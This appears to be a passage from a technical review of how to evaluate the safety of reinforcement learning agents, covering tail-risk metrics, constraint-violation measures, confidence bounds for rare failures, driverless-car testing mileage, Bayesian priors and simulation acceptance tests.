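| Worst fraction of trips | A: average cost | B: average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 |
| 10% | 1 | 10 |
| 1% | 1 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1,000 |

A report that gave only the average of the worst half would make B look twice as bad as A. Notation can also cause confusion, since Tetteh and Fleming write CVaR with 0.1 for the worst 10%, while *BCPPO* uses "CVaR@95" for the worst 5%.

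Tetteh and Fleming measured this tail for five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and averaged the costs of the ten worst. Across nine combinations of algorithm and task, that average was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the cost budget of 25 per episode.

But only one of those nine combinations, CPO on a task called PointGoal1, was safe on average. Its mean cost was 19 and its CVaR was 139. The other eight also exceeded the budget on the mean, so an evaluator would have rejected them without looking at the tail. CVaR still adds information about them. On the same task, FOCOPS and PPO-Lagrangian had similar mean costs, 52 and 55, but their CVaRs were 134 and 229.

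The main objection to CVaR is that its estimate depends on very few episodes. *BCPPO* evaluates each trained policy on 20 episodes, so the worst 5% is one episode. The reported CVaR for each policy is therefore the largest cost observed in its 20 episodes, as the paper acknowledges.

Suppose an evaluator tests B on 100 trips, with a collision probability of one in 1,000 on each. About 90% of such tests contain no collision and give an estimated CVaR of 0 for the worst 1%. The other 10% give an estimate of 1,000, so no test of this size can produce the true value of 100. With 10,000 trips, the evaluator would expect about ten collisions, and the estimate would fall between 70 and 130 about three-quarters of the time.

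Using the mean instead wouldn't quite solve this, because B's mean depends on the same collision. A test of 100 trips would usually give an estimate of 0 or 10, when the true mean is 1. When costs vary from trip to trip, CVaR is noticeably less reliable than the mean, because every trip contributes to the mean. Averaging over the worst 10% of trips instead of the worst 1% makes the CVaR estimate steadier but gives rare catastrophes less weight.

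CVaR is also still an average. If nine of the ten worst episodes cost nothing and the tenth costs 250, their average is 25, which meets Tetteh and Fleming's budget. The worst case removes that last bit of averaging:

$$C_{\max} = \max_\tau C(\tau)$$

where $\tau$ ranges over all possible episodes. It is 1 for A and 1,000 for B. The worst case suits harm that nobody would accept even once. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot's torque limit, where going over a single time can damage the hardware permanently. Wachi and colleagues describe constraints of this kind, which require every episode to stay within its budget, or every step to stay under a limit, with probability 1.

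But the worst case doesn't reflect how often failures occur. It would still be 1,000 if B crashed on every trip. It is also hard to measure, because the largest cost in a test is only a lower limit on the true worst case. That figure can rise but never fall as the evaluator runs more trips, so a thoroughly tested agent may look worse than a barely tested one.

### When safe periods offset dangerous ones

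With a budget of 1, B is 1 under budget on each of 999 trips and 999 over it on the remaining trip. The shortfalls and the excess add up to exactly zero. Researchers call this cancellation, and it can also happen between the successive policies that an agent uses while it learns. If $J_t$ is the expected cost of the policy in training episode $t$, the ordinary measure of violation over $T$ episodes is

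$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (J_t - d)$$

Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, prove a guarantee for a sum of the differences between each policy's expected cost and the budget. Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, show how weak such a guarantee can be, since policies under budget offset those over it. If the policies alternate between expected costs of 1.5 and 0.5, with a budget of 1, the sum never exceeds 0.5 however long training lasts, although half the policies are over budget.

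The stricter measure counts only the excesses:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max(J_t - d,\, 0)$$

In the alternating example, this comes to 250 after 1,000 episodes and keeps growing. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, call it strong violation. Pandit and colleagues use "cancellation-free violation", and *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) uses "hard constraint violation". The metric excludes cancellation because some harm cannot be undone. Zuo, Wang and He mention power grids, where violations build up mechanical and thermal stress, and automated anaesthesia, where a few severe excursions may injure a patient irreversibly.

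Their algorithm, FlexDOME, aims for a stricter limit than the real one and relaxes it towards the real limit as the agent learns. They prove that its total strong violation stays nearly constant as training continues. The best earlier guarantee they list for comparable methods allowed the total to grow roughly as $T^{6/7}$, or about sevenfold when the number of episodes $T$ increases tenfold. FlexDOME kept violations near zero in their experiments on small random problems with 20 states and five actions. However, they shrank the safety margin by a factor of 100,000 because the theoretical one was too cautious, so the experiments do not test exactly the version that the proof covers.

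Strong violation doesn't distinguish A from B, which is easy to miss given its name. The quantity $J_t$ is already an average over episodes, and it equals 1 for both agents, so with a budget of 1 both have a strong violation of zero. Pandit and colleagues give a similar warning about their own measure: a policy may exceed the budget in some situations and make up for it in others within the same round. To stop episodes from offsetting one another, the evaluator has to calculate the excess of each episode before averaging:

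$$\mathbb{E}[\max(C - d,\, 0)]$$

This is 0 for A and 0.999 for B. It is always at least the amount by which the mean exceeds the budget, and it can be much larger, so an algorithm that limits it must solve a harder problem.

Some proofs about training give guarantees only for the average of all the policies the algorithm produced, although a developer usually releases the last one. Zuo, Wang and He note that such a guarantee may obscure risks in the final policy. Their own guarantee covers the last policy, but still only in terms of its expected cost, which is itself an average.

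### What the final policy's cost leaves out

Suppose both agents learned to drive on public roads, and A caused two collisions along the way while B caused 500. No metric calculated from the finished policies would reveal the difference. The simplest remedy is to report the total cost of training,

$$C_{\text{train}} = \sum_{\text{all training steps}} c_t$$

or the cost rate that Ray and colleagues use. Neither figure shows whether the harm came in many brief lapses or a few long ones.

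*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) proposes a metric called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). For each training episode, the length of the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps is divided by the length of the episode. EMCC is the highest such value in each batch of episodes, averaged over all batches or, optionally, only the worst ones. It is calculated separately for each third of training. If a driving agent sped for one entire trip, the batch containing that trip would score 1. If another agent's longest stretch of speeding was 0.1% of every trip, each of its batches would score 0.001.

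To test the measure, Eckel and colleagues built Circle2D, a set of tasks in which an agent has 50 steps to get as close as possible to the centre of a forbidden circle without entering it. The cost limit was 5. These are the results for three algorithms on the hardest version, including WCSAC, which constrains CVaR instead of the mean:

| Algorithm | Final policy's mean cost | Cost rate in training | EMCC, last third of training |
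|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 8.28 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| WCSAC | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 9.00 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

WCSAC's final policy was almost perfectly safe, but late in training the agent still made excursions into the circle that lasted about half an episode. They can't be detected from the cost rate either, since WCSAC's is the same as CPO's. Taking the highest value from ten episodes per batch should have raised CPO's score, while WCSAC collected only one episode per batch. This makes WCSAC's higher score more convincing, although Eckel and colleagues ran only three seeds per algorithm.

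The results for TRPO-Lagrangian show why EMCC cannot replace the final policy's cost. TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC score in the last third because it had settled on a short path straight through the forbidden circle, which kept its violations brief. But its final policy was well over the cost limit. EMCC also ranks one long violation as worse than several short ones, which seems right for an overheating motor and less so for collisions.

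Episode length can also distort the ordinary cost figures. In the Hopper Velocity speed-limit task, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost per episode early in training than another algorithm, SAC-LB, but its episodes were much shorter because the task allowed them to end early. EMCC, which adjusts for length, was 0.85 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 0.76 for SAC-LB.

### Safety beside task success

Another agent, D, never leaves the depot, so its cost is zero by every metric above. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for testing agents that a buyer cannot inspect, likewise notes that an agent can avoid all safety violations by ending every episode immediately. The buyer therefore needs to know how often the agent completes its task.

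Tetteh and Fleming tried to reduce the worst 10% of costs on PointGoal1, a navigation task, using four kinds of stricter constraint, including some that targeted CVaR directly. As the constraints tightened, the reward fell towards zero, but CVaR stayed above about 130, more than five times the budget. On two tasks in which simulated robots had to run within a speed limit, several methods brought CVaR within the budget and kept the reward high. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the results differed because safe episodes with a high reward were common in the running tasks and rare in navigation, but their experiments do not establish the cause. They compare the tails only of policies that earn similar rewards, so that an idle agent cannot rank best.

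GS and colleagues combine the two requirements in a Unified Reliability Metric, which counts an episode as a failure if the agent misses its goal or exceeds its safety budget. A single number is convenient for accepting or rejecting an agent, and an agent can't score well by being idle or reckless. But the metric gives the same 95% to an agent that harmlessly fails to arrive on 5% of trips and to one that always arrives but injures someone on 5% of them. The score therefore omits a difference that an operator would want to know about before buying an agent.

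Reporting a task failure rate and a violation rate separately solves most of this problem, but it doesn't show how often both happen on the same trip. If each rate is 5%, anywhere from 5% to 10% of trips had at least one of the two. Counting trips in four categories shows the overlap: successful and safe, successful but unsafe, unsuccessful but safe, and unsuccessful and unsafe.

### The smallest sufficient set of numbers

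For A and B alone, two numbers would be enough: the share of trips with any cost, and the average cost of those trips. These are 100% and 1 for A, and 0.1% and 1,000 for B. This pair fails for agent C, which scrapes the kerb on every trip and also has B's collision. All of C's trips have a cost, and the average is 2, which gives little hint of a serious crash. The average of the worst 1% reveals it, and the share of completed trips exposes D:

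| Agent | Trips with any cost | Average cost of the worst 1% | Trips completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: scrapes the kerb every time | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| B: one serious collision | 0.1% | 100 | 99.9% |
| C: both | 100% | 101 | 99.9% |
| D: never leaves the depot | 0% | 0 | 0% |

All three columns are needed. Without the first, A would look the same as an agent that scraped the kerb on only one trip in 100. Without the second, C would look almost the same as A, and without the third, D would appear safest. The costs must be undiscounted, or B's collision at step 500 would count for less than 1% of its actual cost. If the agents learned on public roads, the evaluator also needs a fourth number, the total cost accumulated during training.

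## Confidence bounds when failures are few or absent

The comparison of agents A to D assumed that their true failure rates were known. An evaluator normally has only test results, often with no failures, and must work out how high the true rate could still be.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose an agent fails with probability $p$ in each episode, independently of the others. The probability that it gets through $n$ episodes without a failure is $(1-p)^n$, which falls as $p$ rises. At some value of $p$ a clean test becomes a one-in-twenty event, and that value is the 95% upper confidence bound:

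$$(1-p_U)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If the true rate is above $p_U$, the agent would fail at least once in more than 95% of tests of this size. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and $\ln 0.05$ is about −3, so

$$p_U \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation is slightly conservative. It gives 3% after 100 episodes without a failure, where the exact bound is 2.95%, and 30% after ten, where the exact bound is 25.9%.

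The frozen Pong agent made no attempts at the forbidden move. If Saunders and colleagues watched it for 3,000 episodes, that result rules out failure rates above about one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. An operator who runs a million episodes a day could still see 1,000 failures a day. To rule out rates above one in a million, the researchers would have needed three million episodes without an attempt.

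### When the test contains failures

The same reasoning works for any number of failures $k$. The bound is the value of $p$ at which a result of $k$ failures or fewer would have a probability of only 5%:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,p_U^{\,i}\,(1-p_U)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

Statisticians call this the exact binomial or Clopper–Pearson bound. GS and colleagues use it in their acceptance tests. They calculate it as a quantile of the beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k$, which most spreadsheets can do with a single formula.

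If the exposure is in miles or hours, there are no separate trials to count, and the Poisson distribution takes the place of the binomial. With $\lambda$ failures per mile and $T$ miles, the expected number of failures is $\lambda T$, and the bound solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} e^{-\lambda_U T}\,\frac{(\lambda_U T)^i}{i!} = 0.05$$

With no failures, this gives $\lambda_U = 3.00/T$. One failure raises the bound by 58%, to $4.74/T$, and a second raises it to $6.30/T$. When failures are rare, the binomial and Poisson bounds are almost identical.

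Many people instead use the normal approximation, which takes the observed rate and adds 1.645 times the standard error, calculated with the formula given earlier for the Pong results. For 1,000 episodes, the results are:

| Failures | Observed rate | Exact 95% bound | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.47% | 0.26% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.63% | 0.43% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.69% | 1.52% |

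The normal approximation treats the failure count as following a symmetric bell curve. When the expected count is only one or two, the actual distribution is concentrated near zero, with a long tail toward higher counts. The approximation also calculates the margin of error from the observed failures, so a test that happens to have few failures produces both a low estimate and a small margin. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.3% has at most one failure in about 20% of 1,000-episode tests. In all of those tests, the approximation gives an upper bound below 0.3%, so the bound is wrong four times as often as it should be.

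The upper end of a published interval also depends on whether the interval is one-sided or two-sided. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side, so its upper end is about $3.7/n$ after a test with no failures.

### Rejecting a safe agent

An evaluator with a maximum acceptable failure rate (the threshold) can run 3/threshold episodes and accept the agent only if it never fails. An agent whose failure rate is exactly at the threshold then has a 5% chance of passing. An agent at half the threshold is safe enough by the evaluator's standard, but it has 1.5 expected failures and passes only $e^{-1.5}$ = 22% of the time. An agent at a tenth of the threshold passes $e^{-0.3}$ = 74% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, an agent needs a failure rate almost 60 times lower than the threshold.

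The probability that an agent with a given acceptable rate passes is the power of the test at that rate. The evaluator can raise it by running a longer test and allowing some failures. For a threshold of one in 1,000, these designs all give an agent at the threshold a 5% chance of passing:

| Failures allowed | Episodes | Power at half the threshold | Power at a tenth of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
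| 0 | 3,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 57% | over 99% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 77% | over 99% |

Allowing one or two failures seems worthwhile when the developer believes the agent is ten times better than required. An agent only twice as good as required still has almost a one-in-four chance of being rejected, even with 17,000 episodes.

### Stopping rules and repeated tests

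These figures hold only if the evaluator fixes the length of the test and the number of allowed failures in advance. Suppose she plans a test of 3,000 episodes with no failures allowed, sees one failure, and extends the test to 4,700 episodes with one allowed. After a second failure, she extends it to 6,300 with two allowed. Each design is valid on its own, but an agent exactly at the threshold has three chances to pass and passes 9.4% of the time. If she kept extending the test without limit, such an agent would eventually pass with probability 1.

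She can avoid this by planning three looks at the data in advance and giving each a third of the 5% error allowance. The first look then requires about 4,100 clean episodes instead of 3,000. Formal sequential tests apply the same idea less conservatively, setting the pass mark at each look so that the total chance of a wrong acceptance is 5%.

The stopping rule can change the bound even when the data look the same. If an evaluator tests a car for a fixed million miles and sees one failure, the bound is 4.74 failures per million miles. Suppose another evaluator stops at the first failure, which also comes after a million miles. The probability of driving at least that far without a failure is $e^{-\lambda T}$, and setting it to 5% gives a bound of 3.00 per million miles. This bound is lower because the car must have driven the whole million miles before failing, whereas in the fixed test the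 failure could have come at any point. A reader told only that there was "one failure in a million miles" can't calculate the bound without also knowing the stopping rule.

Retraining causes a related problem. A developer whose agent fails the test usually retrains it and tries again, then releases whichever version passes. If 12 versions are all exactly at the threshold, the probability that at least one passes is

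$$1 - 0.95^{12} = 46\%$$

The same applies to an evaluator who tests 12 separately trained policies and keeps the ones that pass. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% error rate by the number of tests $m$. Each zero-failure test then needs $\ln(m/0.05)$/threshold episodes. For 12 tests and a threshold of one in 1,000, that is about 5,500, less than twice the 3,000 needed without the correction. The correction also reduces power. An agent whose failure rate is a tenth of the threshold now passes 58% of the time instead of 74%.

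If nobody knows how many versions there will be, the developer can allow a 2.5% chance of error on the first test and halve it for each later one. The total never exceeds 5%, and each new version needs about 700 more clean episodes than the one before. Every test needs fresh episodes, because a developer who retrains on the failed episodes and then tests on them again mainly measures whether the agent has memorised them.

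Testing one policy under many conditions also requires a correction. GS and colleagues calculate a bound at each point on a grid of sensor and actuator noise levels, with 90% as an example confidence level. If an agent's failure rate were just above the threshold at 100 grid points, separate tests at 90% confidence would wrongly certify up to ten of those points on average.

### How many miles a driverless car would need

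The best-known application of these formulas is Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show at 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, they would need

$$n = \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1 - 1.09\times10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. Injuries and crashes are more common, so the same calculation gives 3.9 million clean miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

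When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles without a death. The zero-failure bound for that record is about 230 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human rate, so the cars could have been much safer than human drivers or much more dangerous.

Showing that the cars are better than people by some stated amount takes far more driving. If $\lambda_H$ is the human rate and $\lambda_A$ the true rate of the cars, the report's formula is

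$$n = \lambda_A\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta}}{\lambda_H-\lambda_A}\right)^2$$

Here $z_{1-\alpha}$ is 1.645 for 95% confidence, and $z_{1-\beta}$ is 0 for 50% power and 0.842 for 80% power. Showing that cars are 20% safer, with 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles, takes about 5 billion miles of driving at 50% power and 11 billion at 80%. The report gives both figures. At 5 billion miles, the test would miss a real 20% improvement half the time. (The 500 beside the larger figure in the report's summary table is the number of years the 100 cars would need, not billions of miles.) Showing a 5% improvement at 80% power takes 215 billion miles.

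Kalra and Paddock point out that if the cars were wrongly rejected, people would go on dying in crashes that the cars could have prevented. Their mileage figures are optimistic because they treat the human death rate as known and constant, though it had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2025) objects to Kalra and Paddock's use of a 100-car fleet. In their report, that fleet would take 400 years to drive the 8.8 billion miles needed to estimate the death rate to within 20%. Jones calculates that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would take 14 years. The arithmetic is right, and the 400-year figure depends on an arbitrary fleet size. But putting 100,000 cars on public roads is close to releasing them, and Kalra and Paddock were asking what developers can prove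 before release.

Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, notes that the normal approximation behind several such estimates is inaccurate when fatal crashes are few. Using a near-exact Poisson method, Young concludes that American and Chinese fleets would typically need only millions of miles. The method probably explains little of the gap between millions and billions, because the RAND report's figure of 275 million miles is already in the millions and comes from an exact formula. Most of the reduction seems to come from asking instead whether a fleet with between zero and ten fatal crashes has a lower fatal crash rate than human drivers.

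Young's method also counts only half the probability of the observed result, a convention called mid-P. After a test with no failures, this lowers the bound from 3.0/$T$ to 2.3/$T$, so a fleet exactly at the threshold can pass up to 10% of the time.

Replacing the normal approximation with an exact bound can even lengthen the test. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, report that the RAND formula gives a test distance of 243 million miles for cars with 0.412 deaths per 100 million miles. Such cars would average one death over that distance. Under the normal approximation, one death is just few enough to show that their death rate is lower than that of human drivers. But the exact Poisson upper bound is 1.95 deaths per 100 million miles, almost double the human rate, so the cars would fail. Kalra and Paddock do recommend exact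 intervals when there are fewer than 30 events.

### The limits of testing for ultra-high reliability

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades earlier. Critical aircraft systems are commonly required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Under the zero-failure bound, demonstrating this takes three billion hours of operation without a failure. In a 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failure on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for about ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten this to 114 years, but one failure would still be too few to keep the risks of accepting an unsafe system and rejecting a safe one both low.

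Developers can reduce failures by testing, repairing each fault and testing again, but the frequent faults tend to be found early, so testers have to wait longer for each of the rare ones that remain. Butler and Finelli examined this with data from an experiment in which researchers removed bugs from six programs one at a time. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Assuming that this trend continued, they estimated that the program would need 23 repairs to meet the aviation target, and that finding the last bug would take 340,000 years of testing at ten inputs a second.

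*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports the same pattern in a command and control system. After 40 failures, total testing time was 22 times the system's estimated mean time to failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. The paper also warns that a repair may introduce a new fault, possibly worse than the old one, and that only a long failure-free run after the repair can rule this out. This warning is at least as relevant to reinforcement learning, because retraining a neural network may change its behaviour in many situations at once.

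Testing faster than real time helps in some cases. If software handles one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli estimate that a system that just meets the aviation target would take 1.3 years of testing, on average, to fail once. The flight-control systems they consider handle ten or more inputs a second, so the same test would take over a million years. Computers have since become much faster, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that very long simulated tests are now feasible. They also reject hard limits that others had attributed to them, such as a failure probability of one in 10,000 per use. How much anyone can demonstrate depends on the system, the available evidence and the testing budget.

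### What prior evidence can add

The probability that an agent is safe can be far below 95% even when its 95% confidence bound is below the threshold. Suppose developers submit 100 agents, one of which never fails while the other 99 have failure rates just above the threshold. The perfect agent passes, and so do about five of the others by luck, so about five out of six approved agents are too dangerous. To calculate the probability that an approved agent is safe, an evaluator needs some information about the agents' failure rates from before the test.

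Bayesian methods start from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and update it with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini first consider an observer who has no relevant prior knowledge. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, this observer's probability that the system will run for another $t$ hours without one is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure, and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. An evaluator who starts from ignorance must observe a billion hours without failure to have even odds of a billion more. Only strong prior beliefs can reduce the testing needed, and Littlewood and Strigini doubt that developers can usually justify them. If a development method has succeeded in all $n$ of its past uses, they put the probability of success next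 time at $(n+1)/(n+2)$, which is only 90% after eight successes.

Zhao and colleagues propose a middle course, conservative Bayesian inference. Evaluators can rarely defend a complete prior, and when there are few failures the result depends heavily on its exact shape. They may be able to defend something weaker, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is at or below some engineering goal $\epsilon$. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. For a clean test, this puts all of the confidence $\theta$ exactly at $\epsilon$ and the rest just above the claimed bound $p$. Writing $X$ for the unknown failure rate, the probability that the claim is true is then at least

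$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

Solving for the number of clean miles that gives confidence $c$ in $X \le p$:

$$n \approx \frac{1}{p-\epsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}\right)$$

Zhao and colleagues apply this to the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, with a goal 100 times lower. An evaluator who is already 90% confident that the cars meet the goal needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that they are no worse than human drivers. An evaluator who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million miles, well above the 275 million in the RAND report.

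The saving with the stronger prior is less impressive than it looks, because the evaluator begins with 90% confidence, or odds of 9 to 1, and the test only has to roughly double those odds to reach the required 19 to 1. With a prior confidence of 95%, the formula requires no driving, so the dispute is about how the evaluator arrived at $\theta$.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that $\theta$ could come from the record of similar systems, from simulation, or from verifying a simple backup system that contains no machine learning. All three are reasonable evidence, but a goal of about one death per nine billion miles is hard to check. Showing that one earlier car model had met it would take about 27 billion miles without a death. If the goal were only to match human drivers, the evaluator would need less evidence for the prior, but the formula could then never give a bound better than that goal,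 however long the test.

The conservative method requires much more evidence after a failure. To show a rate below 0.412 deaths per 100 million miles after one death, Zhao and colleagues need 1.15 billion miles with a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, and 3.88 billion with the conservative method and 90% prior confidence. The least favourable prior in this case assumes that cars meeting the goal are almost perfect, with one death per $10^{15}$ miles, so under this prior a single death is strong evidence that the cars being tested do not meet it.

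The evaluator chooses that floor of $10^{-15}$ to represent hazards that no software can prevent, such as a tyre failure. The floor makes no difference after a test with no deaths. If there has been one death, raising the floor to $10^{-12}$ would reduce the required distance from 3.88 billion to about 2.2 billion miles. The evaluator should therefore justify the floor as carefully as $\theta$, preferably before any deaths occur.

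Zhao and colleagues show that a prior chosen to give a conservative confidence bound can give an overly optimistic estimate of something else, such as the expected failure rate. An evaluator therefore has to work out the least favourable prior separately for each claim.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

The calculations above assume that episodes or miles are independent trials of a fixed policy under unchanging conditions and that the evaluator notices every failure, but none of these assumptions is guaranteed to hold.

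If neither the agent nor the simulator has any randomness, 3,000 episodes from 30 different starting states count as 30 independent trials, so the bound is 9.5% instead of 0.1%. GS and colleagues avoid this by fully resetting the simulator and drawing a new starting state and new noise for every episode.

Failures can also come in runs. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to a model with two unknowns, the overall failure probability and the probability of failing again immediately after a failure. If the second probability is 90%, failures come in runs of ten on average. A clean test is then about as informative as a clean test with a tenth as many independent episodes, so the bound after $n$ clean episodes is roughly $30/n$. A test with no failures provides no direct evidence about how failures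 cluster, so the evaluator needs another source for the second probability. Language-model agents that share a model or a tool can also fail together.

A bound applies only to the policy that the evaluator tested. If the agent keeps learning, or the developer retrains it, the old clean miles count only as far as someone can argue that the new version is no worse. Continuing their example with 90% prior confidence, Zhao and colleagues calculate how much testing the new version needs at different levels of confidence in that argument. If the old version has driven its 69 million clean miles and the evaluator is certain that the new version is at least as safe, the new version needs no further testing. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million clean miles, and at 80% about 170 million.

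The last figure is more than the old version needed from scratch, because the evaluator had strong prior evidence about the old version's design but has only the comparison for the new one. An extremely long clean record for the old version can even increase the requirement, because in the method's worst case the old version was exceptionally safe and the new one is not.

The same calculation applies when an unchanged car moves to a new city, but safety there is harder to assess because the test may include few trips in the conditions that matter. Suppose a driving agent completes 3,000 trips without a failure, 30 of them in fog. The upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1% overall but 9.5% in fog. In a city where 30% of trips are foggy, these results are compatible with a failure rate of almost 3%.

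In the message Jones was replying to, Strigini agrees that the assumption of unchanging conditions is normally wrong. He still finds the calculation useful, because evidence that can't support a claim under ideal conditions certainly can't support it under worse ones. This is a good defence of using the formulas to reject a claim, but a weaker one of using them to approve an agent.

Unnoticed failures are harder to allow for. If the test software detects only half of all failures, the bound after a clean test doubles to $6/n$, but the evaluator may not know the detection rate. Littlewood and Strigini note that as simulated tests get longer, the main doubt becomes whether the test software and its judgements of failure can be trusted. Suppose an evaluator starts with even odds that an agent is safe and a 1% chance that the failure detector doesn't work at all. Even after unlimited clean episodes,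 there is about a 1% chance that the agent is unsafe and the detector has missed every failure.

Failure logs may also need to record how the system failed. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that either allows a driverless car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, but some logs record only that it was wrong. Salako and Muhammad find that even evaluators who try to interpret such logs cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

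If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, the evaluator can't tell even from a detailed log whether the car would have crashed without braking, and has to reconstruct that from a simulation. Salako and Muhammad do not model errors in these reconstructions, so anyone using their method has to account for them separately.

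## Acceptance tests in simulation and their agreement with reality

A confidence bound applies only to the mix of situations in the test. In a simulator, the evaluator chooses that mix, so two evaluators can both use valid statistics and reach opposite verdicts on the same agent. Running the simulator for longer does not help establish whether the result holds in the real world.

### Choosing the test distribution

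A nominal test uses the conditions the agent trained in, with accurate sensors and controls that carry out the agent's commands exactly. An evaluator can reject an agent that does badly here without running further tests. A good result supports only the claim that the agent has learned its task under ideal conditions.

A test of expected use samples situations as often as they will occur in service, so it is the only kind of test that directly estimates the failure rate in service. It is also the hardest to build, because its designers have to know how often each condition occurs, and records are usually poorest for the rare conditions that matter most.

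A perturbed test adds a disturbance of a stated size, such as noisy sensors. It supports a conditional claim, for example that with this much noise the agent fails in at most 5% of episodes. If $p_k$ is the failure rate under condition $k$, and $w_k$ is the share of service in which that condition occurs, the rate in service is

$$p = \sum_k w_k\,p_k$$

An adversarial test searches for situations in which the agent fails. One failure is enough to prove that a danger exists, but the share of failed tests depends on how good the search is. An agent that passes has survived only that particular search. Any test that favours dangerous situations has the same limits. Liu (2026), in *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation*, proposes ranking simulated traffic scenes by a risk score, built from quantities such as time to collision and lane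 position, and replaying the riskiest ones first. This should find faults sooner than random driving, but a 10% crash rate on such scenes could correspond to almost any crash rate on the road. (Importance sampling, which the next section explains, can recover the true rate if the evaluator knows how often each scene occurs.)

### An acceptance test with 10,000 episodes per condition

GS and colleagues propose CORE-RL, a procedure for agents that a buyer cannot inspect. It needs only the actions that an agent returns for given observations. Their example is a telecoms operator that buys antenna and power controls from several suppliers. A supplier may have trained its agent for a different objective, or in a simulator with unrealistically clean signals, so the buyer tests the agent first without noise and then with it.

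They tried the procedure on 12 policies, trained with four algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Two of the algorithms, PPO and TRPO, are standard ones that maximise reward and ignore cost. The other two are their Lagrangian versions, which adjust a penalty to keep the average cost per episode at or below 25. In the Ant task, a four-legged robot has to run within a speed limit. In the Car and Point tasks, the robot again has to reach goals among hazards.

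After 10 million steps of training, the researchers froze each policy and ran it for 10,000 episodes under each test condition. They counted failures with the Unified Reliability Metric, which covers both missed goals and exceeded budgets, and set the safety budget at 100. To pass, a policy needed an upper bound of at most 5% on its failure rate, at 90% confidence. The researchers tested each policy on grids of nine or more conditions and applied the Bonferroni correction within each grid. These are the observed failure rates without noise, with the upper bounds in brackets:

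| Algorithm | Ant | Car | Point |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 99.13% (99.33%) | 19.52% (20.44%) | 10.60% (11.32%) |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 80.93% (81.82%) | 13.69% (14.49%) | 7.75% (8.38%) |
| TRPO | 99.88% (99.94%) | 19.70% (20.63%) | 12.28% (13.05%) |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.81% (1.04%) | 4.60% (5.10%) | 2.87% (3.28%) |

Only two of the 12 policies passed, both trained with TRPO-Lagrangian. The same algorithm's Car policy had an observed rate of 4.60% but failed because its bound was 5.10%. If GS and colleagues had tested it under only this condition, the bound would have been about 4.88% and the policy would have passed. The bound was higher because they tested nine conditions and wanted all nine bounds to hold together.

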